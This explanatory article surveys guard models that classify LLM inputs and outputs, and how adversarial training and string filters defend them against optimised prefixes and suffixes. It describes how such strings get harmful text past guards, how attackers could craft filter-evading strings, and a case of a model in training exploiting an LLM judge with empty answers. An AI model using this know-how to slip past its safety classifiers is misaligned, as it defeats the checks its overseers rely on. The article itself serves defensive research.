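# Adversarial training and string filters as defences of guard models against adversarial prefixes and suffixes

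## What is a guard model, and which defences were proposed for it?

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of a large language model as harmful or harmless. Developers add one because the model that answers the user (the base model) is trained to refuse harmful requests but does not do so reliably. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get a base model to answer a request it would normally refuse. When the guard flags a text, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer.

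A short string added to a harmful request or answer can make a guard model pass text it would otherwise have flagged. Researchers have proposed two defences. One is adversarial training, which means training the guard on correctly labelled texts that contain such strings. The other is a string filter, a separate check that looks for the added string itself.

### From text to score to verdict

A guard is a function *s* that takes a text *x* and returns a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the text is more likely harmful. The developer picks a threshold τ. The guard flags the text if *s(x)* ≥ τ and lets it through otherwise.

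Many guards are themselves language models, which makes the score easy to get. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a model at Meta to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability of that first token serves as the score. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters that works on the same principle. The developer puts a yes/no question about the text, such as whether it promotes violence, and the model produces a raw value for each answer, z_yes and z_no. The score is

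s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The score *s* depends only on the difference between the two values. When they are equal, *s* is 0.5, so using the usual threshold of 0.5 means choosing the likelier answer. Some guards return a verdict without a score. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, calls these guards label-only, and a developer who uses one cannot adjust the threshold.

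A guard model's threshold determines which mistakes it makes. For example, a filter meant to keep physical injuries out of children's stories might give "she fell and broke her wrist" a score of 0.90, "he hit the ice and lay very still" 0.03 and "she cut the cake" 0.01 (these scores are invented). A threshold of 0.5 blocks the first sentence but lets the second through, which is a miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 blocks the second sentence too. Lowering it further to 0.005, to be safe, also blocks the harmless sentence about the cake, which is a false positive.

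Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research built a filter much like this one in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to block story continuations that introduce an injury, and set its threshold extremely low, at about 0.002. The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious continuations in an ordinary test set of about 100,000. It also blocked 24.5% of the harmless ones, or roughly 24,000 sentences, so about nine in ten of the blocked sentences were harmless. This did the project little harm, because human raters judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones and the story generator could write another sentence, whereas a chat service can't replace a customer's question if it blocks one.

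Commercial guards therefore sit at the other end of the scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic chose thresholds at which the guard refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. *ReGA* (2025) describes an intermediate option, a safeguard with two possible settings. The first maximises accuracy on a set of labelled examples. The second sets the threshold at the lowest safety score of any harmless example in the set, so that all the harmless examples pass, however many harmful texts also pass.

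A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Kanwat measured both for five recent guards, with no attack and a threshold of 0.5. One of the five, gpt-oss-safeguard, outputs only a label, not a score.

| Guard | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% |
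| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% |

The guards rank in opposite order in the two columns. With five guards that could be chance, but much of the difference between them seems to come from where each one sets the boundary between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard, for instance, has a middle label, "controversial", which Kanwat counted as unsafe. The harmless texts include prompts that other researchers had collected because guards tend to flag them by mistake, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

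The usual measure of an attack on a guard is the bypass rate, which is calculated only on harmful texts that the guard flags on their own. It is the share of those texts that the guard passes once someone adds a string. ShieldGemma flagged 168 of the 600 harmful texts in this test, so even an attack with a 100% bypass rate would remove protection from only 28% of them.

### Guards on the way in and on the way out

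An input guard reads the user's prompt, and an output guard reads the base model's response. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users mostly make requests and models mostly answer them, but a developer can use one model for both by changing the wording of its instructions.

Responses are often easier to judge than prompts. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tested a Meta guard model that handles images together with text. It caught 62.3% of harmful prompts, with 5.2% false positives, and 91.6% of harmful responses, with 1.6% false positives. They attribute this difference to ambiguous prompts. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks how to buy "this", nobody can tell whether the request is harmless until the response shows which object is meant.

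Chat services display an answer while the model is still producing it, so an output guard that waits for the full answer acts too late. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the predecessor of the Anthropic system above, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore had the output guard compute a new score at every token and cut the answer off as soon as the score crossed the threshold. A response can also look harmless when read without the request, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input guard with one that scores the response together with the prompt.

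### Added strings and jailbreak chains

An adversarial prefix or suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the start or end of a text to change a model's verdict or behaviour. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) write the suffix case as *P* + α, where *P* is the harmful prompt and α is the added string. They also define two more general cases: insertion, where α can go anywhere in the prompt as one block, and infusion, where its tokens are scattered through the prompt. They knew of no infusion attacks at the time.

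Research on image classifiers usually assumes that an attacker must keep the change too small for a person to notice. Kumar and colleagues point out that this assumption makes little sense here. The person typing the prompt is the attacker and has nobody to hide the string from, so it can look like gibberish and can even be longer than the request it accompanies. Defences that rely on small changes therefore do not apply, but a filter could find a string that looks like gibberish.

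A universal string would ideally make the guard pass every text that contains it, and real ones approximate this by working on many texts. Universal strings matter more than single-use ones because once one attacker has found one, anybody can paste it. Sharma and colleagues use "universal jailbreak" for something different, a prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on the great majority of questions in some field. Such a strategy need not contain any fixed string, so a string filter may have nothing to match. A defence that stops universal jailbreaks in tests may also never have been tested against a universal string.

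An attacker usually has to do more than fool the guard. When an output guard checks a base model's responses, the attacker has to get the base model to produce a harmful answer and then get that answer past the guard. This is a jailbreak chain, and each component adds a step. The output guard is the difficult step because the attacker writes the prompt but not the response.

Chi and colleagues measured that difficulty using optimised strings and 100 harmful text conversations. Adding strings to the prompt raised the share of harmful prompts that their guard let through from 4% to 72%. When the guard judged the response instead, a string in the prompt raised the share from 16% to 30%, while a string in the response raised it to 75%. The guard was therefore no more robust when it judged responses. The protection came from the difficulty of getting a string into the response, and it lasts only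 as long as attackers cannot make the base model include the string in its output.

For the same reason, a guard's bypass rate can differ widely from a system's attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the whole system returns the harmful content. If a string gets 80% of harmful answers past the guard, but the base model gives a harmful answer in only 25% of attempts when the string is present, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Kanwat measures only the bypass rate.

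### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find a working string depends on the attacker's access to the guard. An attacker who has the weights, the numbers that training set inside the model, can compute how every possible change to the string would move the score. One who sees only scores can try changes and keep the ones that help. One who sees only verdicts learns less from each try, because most changes leave the verdict the same. An attacker with no access has to hope that a string found on another model also works on this one.

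Slides from the US standards institute NIST divide attacker knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box. White-box reliably means access to the weights, but the meaning of black-box varies between papers. In the 2024 paper that proposed the two remedies, a black-box attacker can query the guard for its output probabilities, while Kanwat's black-box attacker sees no scores. When comparing black-box results, it therefore helps to check what each attacker could see.

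An attacker can also have access to a guard without knowing how it is defended. For example, they may have its weights but not know that a filter runs in front of it.

### The two proposals of 2024

The pairing of adversarial training with string filters comes from *PRP*, a paper that Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues presented at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They found that a universal prefix, when carried into the base model's response, removed most of the protection provided by the guard models of early 2024.

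*PRP* (2024) suggests two defences in five sentences on future work, but tests neither. The first is adversarial training of the guard over universal prefixes, which the paper warns is computationally difficult because the attack has to run inside the training loop. The second is "advanced string-matching filters" that detect the prefixes or suffixes. The paper says these filters might strike a different balance between security and computation, but doesn't say which of the two they would favour. The future work section is in the ACL version of August 2024 but not in the first preprint, from February.

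Both ideas were older than the ACL paper. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues adversarially trained an output classifier on deceptive examples written by people, which roughly doubled the time their contractors took to find the next failure. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2023 on adversarial training and on perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model finds improbable. The ACL paper proposed these defences for the guard instead of the base model, and identified a specific kind of string to train on or filter out. Three months later, Chi and colleagues recommended adversarial training against manipulated images and perplexity filters against added text for Meta's image guard, though they expected that attackers could probably get round the filters.

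The paper's five sentences on these defences don't say how much work each would take. A string that fools the guard may stop working after another round of training, so the developer has to keep searching for new strings as training continues. A filter needs no such search, but it has to run on every text that users send or receive. The paper also doesn't specify whether the filter would check prompts, responses or both. Its own attack ultimately places a string in the response, so a filter that checks only prompts might miss it.

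It is also unclear how well these defences work on strings that nobody has collected yet. Kumar and colleagues note that automated search can produce new ones without end. A guard trained on a thousand of them may have learned something general or only those thousand. To find out which, the developer has to test it on held-out attacks, which are kinds of attack kept out of the training data. A filter that matches known patterns has the same problem more obviously, because it misses strings that don't fit those patterns.

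False alarms are another concern. Earlier in the same paper, Mangaokar and colleagues themselves criticise existing checks for unusual prompts as prone to false positives. Training can also cause false alarms if a guard learns to treat any odd-looking text as a sign of harm. A refusal budget of 0.1% leaves little room for false alarms from either source.

The hardest question is whether either defence works against attackers who know about it. Adversarial training and string filters both start from strings made to beat an undefended guard. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a string that fools the guard and also looks ordinary. An attacker who has the retrained weights can repeat the search on them. Tests with such adaptive attacks matter most for guards like Llama Guard, whose weights anyone can download.

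## How is a guard trained against adversarial strings, and what does it cost?

In ordinary training, a developer feeds the guard labelled texts and adjusts its weights until its scores match the labels. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. The developer looks for the string that best fools the current guard, adds it to the text, and trains the guard on the combination with the correct label. The search makes this method computationally demanding, and most versions that need less computation replace it with something easier.

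### The objective

The usual mathematical statement comes from research on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For a guard and added strings, it becomes

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{|α| ≤ m} L(s_θ(x + α), y) ]

where:

- θ stands for the guard's weights, and s_θ(x) is the score that a guard with those weights gives to text x.
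- D is the source of the training texts, each with a correct label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. E is the average over them.
- α is the added string (a prefix or a suffix), and m is the largest number of tokens it may have.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the score is. It equals −ln(s) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one, so it is close to zero when the guard is right and grows without limit as the guard becomes confidently wrong.

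The maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the string that produces the highest loss. The minimisation is the training, which changes the weights to reduce that loss. The formula averages over texts but counts only the worst string for each text, so if a guard resists 999 strings out of a thousand, its loss on that text still depends only on the one that works.

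If the loss on a text stays small under every permitted change, no permitted change can fool the classifier on that text. This guarantee attracted Mądry and colleagues to the formula, but it holds only if the search finds the worst change. They had some evidence that it does for images. They took five images from each of two datasets, started the search from 100,000 random points around each image, and reached similar losses nearly every time. Even so, under the strongest attack they tried, their best classifier of small colour photographs was right only 46% of the time, and their classifier of handwritten digits was right 89% of the time.

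A limit on how much each pixel can change also ensures that a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat, but a limit on the length of an added string doesn't preserve what a text means. Ten tokens are enough to turn a harmless message into a harmful request, which makes the label y wrong. If a developer applied the formula literally to harmless texts, the search would select such additions, and the training would teach the guard to pass the resulting harmful requests.

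The developer therefore has to check that each string doesn't change the text's meaning, or search for strings only on harmful texts. Chi and colleagues say an attacker could in principle make a guard flag a safe conversation, but they don't see what the attacker would gain, which is a reason to settle for harmful texts.

### Why the search is hard for text

An image attack can compute which small changes in pixel brightness raise the loss, make them, and repeat. An attack on text can't make such small changes because there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

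The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the developer can compute the direction in which changing those numbers would raise the loss. But a small step in that direction almost always produces an embedding that matches no token, and replacing it with the nearest real token's embedding may undo the gain. The search therefore has to try actual tokens and check how the guard scores the result.

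Training can't cover every adversarial string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens, and practical searches test only a tiny fraction of them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts the effort for one string at hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. When a search fails, the developer can't tell whether no working string exists or the search missed it. In practice, the guard trains against the worst string found in the time available, so the guarantee in the formula no longer applies.

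### One training step

Suppose that a guard gives a harmful text a score of 0.97. The search finds a string that lowers the score to 0.20, so at a threshold of 0.5 the guard would now pass the text. (These scores are invented.) The developer trains on both versions:

| Text | Correct label | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text alone | 1 | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| Harmful text with string | 1 | 0.20 | 1.609 |

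Almost all of the total loss of 1.639 comes from the text with the string. For a guard that computes its score from the values of a "yes" and a "no" answer, the loss changes at a rate of s − y as the gap between the two values grows. This rate is −0.03 for the text alone and −0.80 for the text with the string. If the two texts affect the weights in similar ways, about 96% of the update to the weights also comes from the text with the string.

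After the update, the same string might lower the score only to 0.60, and the guard would flag the text again. The developer then repeats the search on the updated guard and may find a different string that lowers the score to 0.25, which is used in the next round of training. Ordinary training on difficult examples doesn't include this repeated search. The process ends when the developer can no longer find strings that work or, more often, when the developer's budget runs out.

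The plain text contributes little to this update, but keeping it in helps protect the guard's performance on ordinary inputs, which hundreds of updates on strange-looking inputs can damage. If the plain text's score slips to 0.60, its loss rises to 0.511 and starts to push the weights back towards scoring it correctly.

### Why harmless texts need the strings too

If every training text with an adversarial string attached is harmful, the guard can classify all of them correctly just by detecting the string, which is much easier than judging whether a request is dangerous. The developer would see the loss fall and the bypass rate drop to nearly zero, but the guard would be a very large neural network working as a string filter.

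The developer prevents this shortcut by attaching the same strings to harmless texts and labelling the results harmless. If the strings appear equally often on both kinds of text, their presence doesn't help predict the label, so the guard has to judge the rest of the text.

Harmless texts that carry the string have little effect on training at first. The string was built to make the guard answer "safe", so such a text might score 0.01, with a loss of 0.010. These examples start to matter when the guard begins to flag any text that carries the string. If the harmless text's score rises to 0.90, its loss becomes 2.303, which is more than the harmful text with the string produced at the start. The guard can reduce both losses only by telling the two texts apart.

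Harmless texts without strings don't serve this purpose. Xhonneux and colleagues found a related failure in R2D2, an adversarially trained chat model from 2024 whose training mixed attacked harmful requests with ordinary conversations. They wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests in the training data. R2D2 often refused them, apparently because it had learned to refuse requests in that style. Earlier tests missed this because they measured the model's usefulness without the chat format it uses in practice. A guard could likewise learn to judge texts by their style.

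*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) further trains an existing guard, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless prompts disguised with the same techniques. The disguises are meant to preserve what each prompt asks for. The training loss is the sum of the losses on the original and disguised prompts, weighted equally. For harmless prompts, the search looks for disguises that cause the guard to flag them by mistake, so the training examples cover both kinds of error. The resulting guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the harmless prompts in six ordinary datasets. However, the disguises rewrite whole prompts, so these results are weak evidence of how the guard handles short optimised strings.

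Adversarial training can make a guard more likely to flag harmless text that contains the kind of string used in the attack. In Kanwat's test, the share of such texts flagged rose from 0.2% before training to 0.7% afterwards. This increase probably matters little to a chat service, because ordinary users hardly ever send such text. A rise in false positives on clean text would matter far more, and Kanwat found one case. On a set of difficult harmless prompts, one of the training runs raised the share flagged by 2.75 percentage points, exceeding the two-point increase Kanwat had set as acceptable.

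Developers can also overestimate the benefit of training if they keep the threshold fixed. If training raises the guard's scores for harmful and harmless texts alike, fewer attacks succeed at a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the old guard's threshold would have had much the same effect without any training. A fair comparison requires resetting the threshold after training so that the old and new guards flag the same share of harmless texts, then counting how many attacks each guard misses.

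### What a fresh string at every step would cost

The largest guard in *PRP*'s experiments was a 70-billion-parameter chat model instructed to judge whether a response was harmful. Finding one universal prefix for it took up to 70 minutes on four A100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs), or 4.7 GPU-hours. At that rate, finding a new string for each of 10,000 training steps would take about 47,000 GPU-hours, or 16 months on the same four GPUs.

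Searching for one string takes roughly 500 times as long as the weight update that uses it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For a 70-billion-parameter guard and a batch of 16 texts with 512 tokens each, an update therefore takes about 3.4 × 10^15 operations, or 34 seconds on a GPU that performs 10^14 operations per second.

The total of 47,000 GPU-hours depends heavily on the size of the guard and the number of training steps, and many guards have far fewer than 70 billion parameters. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences that also introduced R2D2, reports that finding a string against a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on one A100. At that rate, 10,000 strings take about 3,300 GPU-hours. Chi and colleagues trained their image guard for only 3,600 steps, which would take 1,200 GPU-hours at the same rate. But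 each of these strings targets a single text, while the *PRP* string worked across a set of 20 responses. Finding a separate string for each of the 16 texts in a batch would raise the total for 3,600 steps to about 19,000 GPU-hours.

These figures may all be too low, because they come from searches against models that were not trained to resist the search. *HarmBench* shows that the same search makes much less progress against R2D2. If adversarial training works, the search will use its whole time limit at most steps late in the training run and often find nothing.

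At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, 47,000 GPU-hours cost $94,000. A large AI company could afford that for an important guard, but few university labs could, and the developer has to pay again for each new version. But the trained guard costs no more to run than the original, so a service that checks billions of messages might pay a lot for training to avoid even a small extra cost per message.

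### Reusing strings

Finding a set of strings once, storing them, and training on them like any other data takes the least compute. At the compute per string in *PRP*, finding 100 strings for the 70-billion-parameter guard takes 467 GPU-hours, regardless of how long training lasts. Developers already train guards on ready-made attacks. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) cites WildGuard, whose training data includes adversarial examples.

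Training on a fixed set of strings omits the repeated search. The strings were the worst ones for the guard's original weights, but they may stop working after a few hundred updates. Their loss is then near zero and the guard learns nothing more from them, even if a new search would immediately find a string that works. Xhonneux and colleagues don't count this approach as a rival to their own method, because it never adapts to the model as it changes. *HarmBench* also notes that earlier work reported negative results for simpler forms of adversarial training on language models.

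R2D2 was designed to keep the adversarial strings current without starting each search from scratch. It trained a chat model to refuse rather than a guard to classify, but the same method works for either. The developers kept a pool of 180 attack texts. At each of 500 steps, they took eight from the pool, briefly optimized them against the model's current weights, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the texts to keep the attacks varied.

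R2D2's whole training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. That is about a tenth of the roughly 1,300 GPU-hours it would have taken to build eight new strings at each of the 500 steps, at 20 minutes per string. But most of the pool is slightly out of date at any moment, because each text is updated only about once every 22 steps, and only with a short search.

R2D2 became harder to attack. The kind of attack used in its training succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, the next most comparable robust model. R2D2 improved less against attacks that looked different from the ones in the pool. It scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a model built on the same base without this training, though the two models also differed in other parts of their training.

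A developer can also make each search smaller by training only on short strings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites some theoretical and experimental work suggesting that this can protect against longer strings.

### Changing the numbers instead of the tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues took a different route. The search is hard because it has to end on real tokens, so they dropped that requirement. Their method leaves the text as it is and adds a small vector δ_i to the embedding of each token i. The inner problem becomes

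max L(E(v_1) + δ_1, …, E(v_n) + δ_n; y), with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every i,

where E(v_i) is the embedding of token v_i and ε limits how far each embedding may move. They set ε at between 5% and 10% of the typical size of an embedding.

This search works as it does for images. The developer computes the direction that raises the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and pulls the result back if it has moved further than ε. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to this fast search. Xhonneux and colleagues needed only ten steps. By their count, R2D2 used about 128 times as many passes through the model for each adversarial example, and 299 times as many for the whole training.

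The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text that a user could type. Training only slightly shifts the embeddings of tokens already in the prompt, while an attacker's suffix adds 20 new tokens of any kind. Mathematically, a guard that withstands these shifts isn't guaranteed to withstand the suffix. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the protection carried over for the five chat models they trained, but this is an experimental result and might not hold elsewhere.

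Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the model, by perturbing the hidden activations, which are the numbers computed in its intermediate layers. There is no standard choice of which layers to perturb or by how much. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 search steps and perturbed the embeddings and three deeper layers. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, perturbed one layer with eight steps, after trying several layers and perturbation sizes and keeping the best. That tuning also takes compute, which comparisons of compute per step leave out.

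The experiments by He and colleagues are the closest to a direct comparison for guards because they trained language models as classifiers, though the tasks were not about safety. In the main task, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and the attacker adds ten tokens to change the verdict. The table gives the share of correctly classified reviews that the attack flipped, with the compute per training step (in trillions of operations) in brackets.

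| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Refreshed pool of strings | 58% (3,750) | 35% (331) | 19% (162) |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% (185) | 35% (76) | 19% (32) |
| Perturbed hidden activations | 2% (167) | 10% (66) | 14% (29) |

Perturbing hidden activations was the most effective method here and took the least compute. The pool took 5 to 22 times as much, and the search for strings accounted for over 97% of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pool, because He and colleagues chose the number of rounds to fit their budget and say that more rounds might have helped. Embeddings and hidden activations are also hard to compare, because the embedding version trained only a small set of extra weights, while the other trained the whole model. The ratios are far below the 299 of Xhonneux and colleagues,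 mostly because the compute a pool needs depends on how long the developer lets the search run.

The ranking reversed on short inputs. He and colleagues also used a password-checking task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, so ten added tokens made up a large part of the text. With Pythia 1.4B, the attack flipped 92% of the undefended model's correct answers. It flipped 88% after training on hidden activations, but only 4% after training on the pool. He and colleagues suggest that training on hidden activations transfers poorly when the added string is about as long as the text.

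This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, but it could matter a lot for guards. An input guard often reads a single sentence, and an attacker can easily add a string of the same length. An output guard usually reads several paragraphs. If the result holds for guards, the methods that need less compute would suit output guards better than input guards, and developers of input guards would still have to spend the extra compute on real strings. MixAT mixes some real strings into embedding training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, it takes about as long to run as embedding training alone.

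Training on hidden activations also lowered accuracy on clean film reviews, from 100% to 95% for the Qwen model and from 98% to 95% for the Llama model. A researcher might accept this in exchange for a drop in successful attacks from 97% to 2%. But for a commercial guard that can refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a loss of several points would be unacceptable if even a small part of it came from flagging harmless texts.

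To make training on hidden activations even more efficient, He and colleagues ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed, and trained only a small module inside the model instead of all its weights. This saved 29.6% of the compute on average and cut peak memory by more than half in the two models they measured, but it weakened the protection. The attack flipped 15% of reviews for Llama instead of 2%, and 33% for Pythia instead of 14%. When they removed half of those neurons, the share for Pythia rose to 89%, because perturbations that fooled the smaller copy were no longer useful for training the full model.

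### Training against another model

The last substitute uses a second model as the attacker, which learns to write texts that help train the guard. Once trained, it can produce a new text in seconds. DuoGuard, from *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), is an example. According to *MrGuard* (2025), DuoGuard's developers use reinforcement learning to update a data generator and the guard together over repeated rounds. The guard's mistakes can therefore influence what the generator writes next, much as the weights in the min-max objective influence the search.

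DuoGuard beat the larger Llama Guard 3 8B by more than 10% on average across English, French, Spanish and German, as measured by F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. Its developers built the method mainly to make up for the shortage of training data in languages other than English. The results measure general detection and don't show whether DuoGuard resists optimised strings. A generator that writes readable text may not produce the gibberish that a direct search finds, so the guard may never be trained on any.

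Qi and colleagues also use an automated attacker to generate the examples, but theirs needs no training. It draws on a growing collection of ways to disguise a prompt. For each training text, it makes a limited number of attempts against the current guard and stops at the first one that causes a mistake. If all of them fail, the guard trains on the last attempt. This limits the computation in each step and requires only the guard's verdicts, not its weights. But trying a handful of readable disguises is a much weaker search than the one that finds optimised strings, so a guard that withstands these attempts may still fail against those strings. A developer worried about both could train on disguised prompts and a small pool of real optimised strings, with harmless examples of each.

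## Does the training carry over to strings the guard has not seen?

Adversarial training usually protects a classifier against new strings that resemble the ones it was trained on. This protection can weaken when the attacker uses a better search, or disappear when they put the string in a different part of the text.

A new string can differ from the training strings in several ways:

- wording: it consists of other tokens, but comes from the same kind of search
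- length
- position: the attacker puts it before or inside the text instead of after it
- search method: the attacker uses a different program, or runs the same one for longer
- readability: it looks like ordinary prose instead of gibberish.

Much of the evidence comes from models other than guards. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrained a model that marks answers as right or wrong, and *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trained chat models to refuse. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023) did train a small guard, using texts with random words added. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language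 Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on newly written prompts but did not train any.

| Study | What was new in the test | Search run against the trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Wording | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Wording, search method, sometimes length | No |
| Howe and colleagues | Wording, length, position, search method | Yes |
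| Fu and colleagues | Wording, length, search method, readability | Mostly |
| Young | Wording, readability | No |

The last column matters because a string found on another model may fail on the trained one, even if a new search on the trained model would find one that works. Kanwat also tested trained guards on held-out attacks, as part of a comparison with filters.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard on jailbreak prompts and raised the share it caught from 58% to 92%. This is weak evidence that the training carries over to unseen strings, because the gain could come from recognising patterns seen in training.

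### New wording

Zhao and colleagues studied judges, which are language models that compare a response with a reference answer and output "yes" if the two agree. Developers use these verdicts as rewards when they train other models. Many judges accepted very short responses that contained no answer. On one set of questions, a judge based on Llama 3 70B accepted such responses 66% of the time on average. The problem became apparent when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only these responses, which the judge kept accepting.

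To fix this, the researchers started from 160,000 graded responses that an earlier team had used to train a judge. They sampled 20,000 of these, had a model write new answers to the questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it "no". They then tested the retrained judges on ten empty responses that didn't appear in the training data. Some were punctuation or words in other languages, which look quite unlike a truncated English sentence.

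The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, but the added examples account for only part of this. On one set of questions, the judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the empty responses 9.0% of the time before any judge training and 0.1% after ordinary judge training, so the added examples could reduce the rate very little. On a harder set, the acceptance rate for one of the ten responses fell from 20.3% to 10.9% with ordinary training and to 2.0% with the added examples. A larger retrained judge, with 32 billion parameters, still accepted one of the ten 5.1% of the time on the harder set.

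In the tests, the training did not appear to make the smaller judge reject good answers more often. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This result is encouraging for guards, but the judge's task was easier. The judge could learn to answer "no" whenever a response has no content, which is always correct. A similar rule wouldn't work for a guard, because both harmful and harmless texts can contain adversarial strings. The test also used a fixed list of ten responses, so it doesn't show how easily someone could find another that works on the retrained judge.

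### New search methods

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation needed to optimise strings. Their guard, the Adversarial Prompt Shield, has only 66 million parameters. They trained it on safe and unsafe conversations, adding to both kinds a suffix of ten or twenty random items, either words alone or a mixture of words and punctuation.

The noise training worked well against noise. Without it, adding ten random words lowered the guard's average F1 score from 77.1 to 52.6. A guard trained on random words scored 74.2 with the words added, though the training lowered its score on clean text by about two points, to 75.2.

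They then tested the guards on optimised suffixes, which were not in any guard's training data. The table gives the attack success rate for the whole system.

| Base model | No guard | Guard without noise training | Guard trained on 20 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 90.8% | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Falcon | 88.7% | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Guanaco | 61.3% | 43.5% | 24.8% |

More than half of the total reduction of up to 60 percentage points that Kim and colleagues emphasise comes from having a guard at all. For Falcon, the guard without noise training removed 37 points and the noise training another 24. Noise helped more when it resembled the real suffixes. With Vicuna, training on ten random words left an attack success rate of 61.3%, compared with 48.5% for a mixture of ten words and punctuation marks.

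These suffixes were optimised to make the base model answer, not to fool the guard, so to the guard they were just another kind of noise. An attacker who knew about the guard would search for a string that beats both models, and training on random noise probably prepares the guard poorly for that. When Howe and colleagues trained small classifiers on random tokens and then ran a strong search against them, the attack's success rate fell only from above 95% to below 75%. Larger classifiers gained even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn a simple rule about unexpected suffixes, which stops some attacks but doesn't help a large model that already resists the easy ones.

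Training on the strong search worked much better. Howe and colleagues turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion) into classifiers. The tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding in which of two conversations an assistant behaved less harmfully. The last task is the closest to a guard's work, and no model reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack.

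Each round of training began with a search for ten-token suffixes that fooled the current classifier on 200 texts, and the results went into a pool. The classifier then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. The sampling favoured recent attacks and those with a high loss. The search grew from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training, because a short search rarely fooled the later classifiers.

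After five rounds, the success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. Like a bypass rate, this success rate counts only texts that the classifier got right without a string, but it includes mistakes in both directions.

The protection held when Howe and colleagues doubled the search to 128 steps. It also carried over, at every size, to a different and weaker search that adds 25 tokens. This search draws its tokens from a language model, so the strings look less like gibberish, and on a sample of texts they got past a perplexity filter that Howe and colleagues had built. The trained classifiers resisted strings that the filter missed, which is useful evidence for combining the two defences.

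Fu and colleagues got less consistent results with chat models. They trained the models on suffixes from one strong search and tested them against four other searches. Two of these almost never succeeded after training. With the other two, the results depended on the base model, and for the worse cases they report only that training kept the success rate at or below 50%. They suggest training on several kinds of attack at once.

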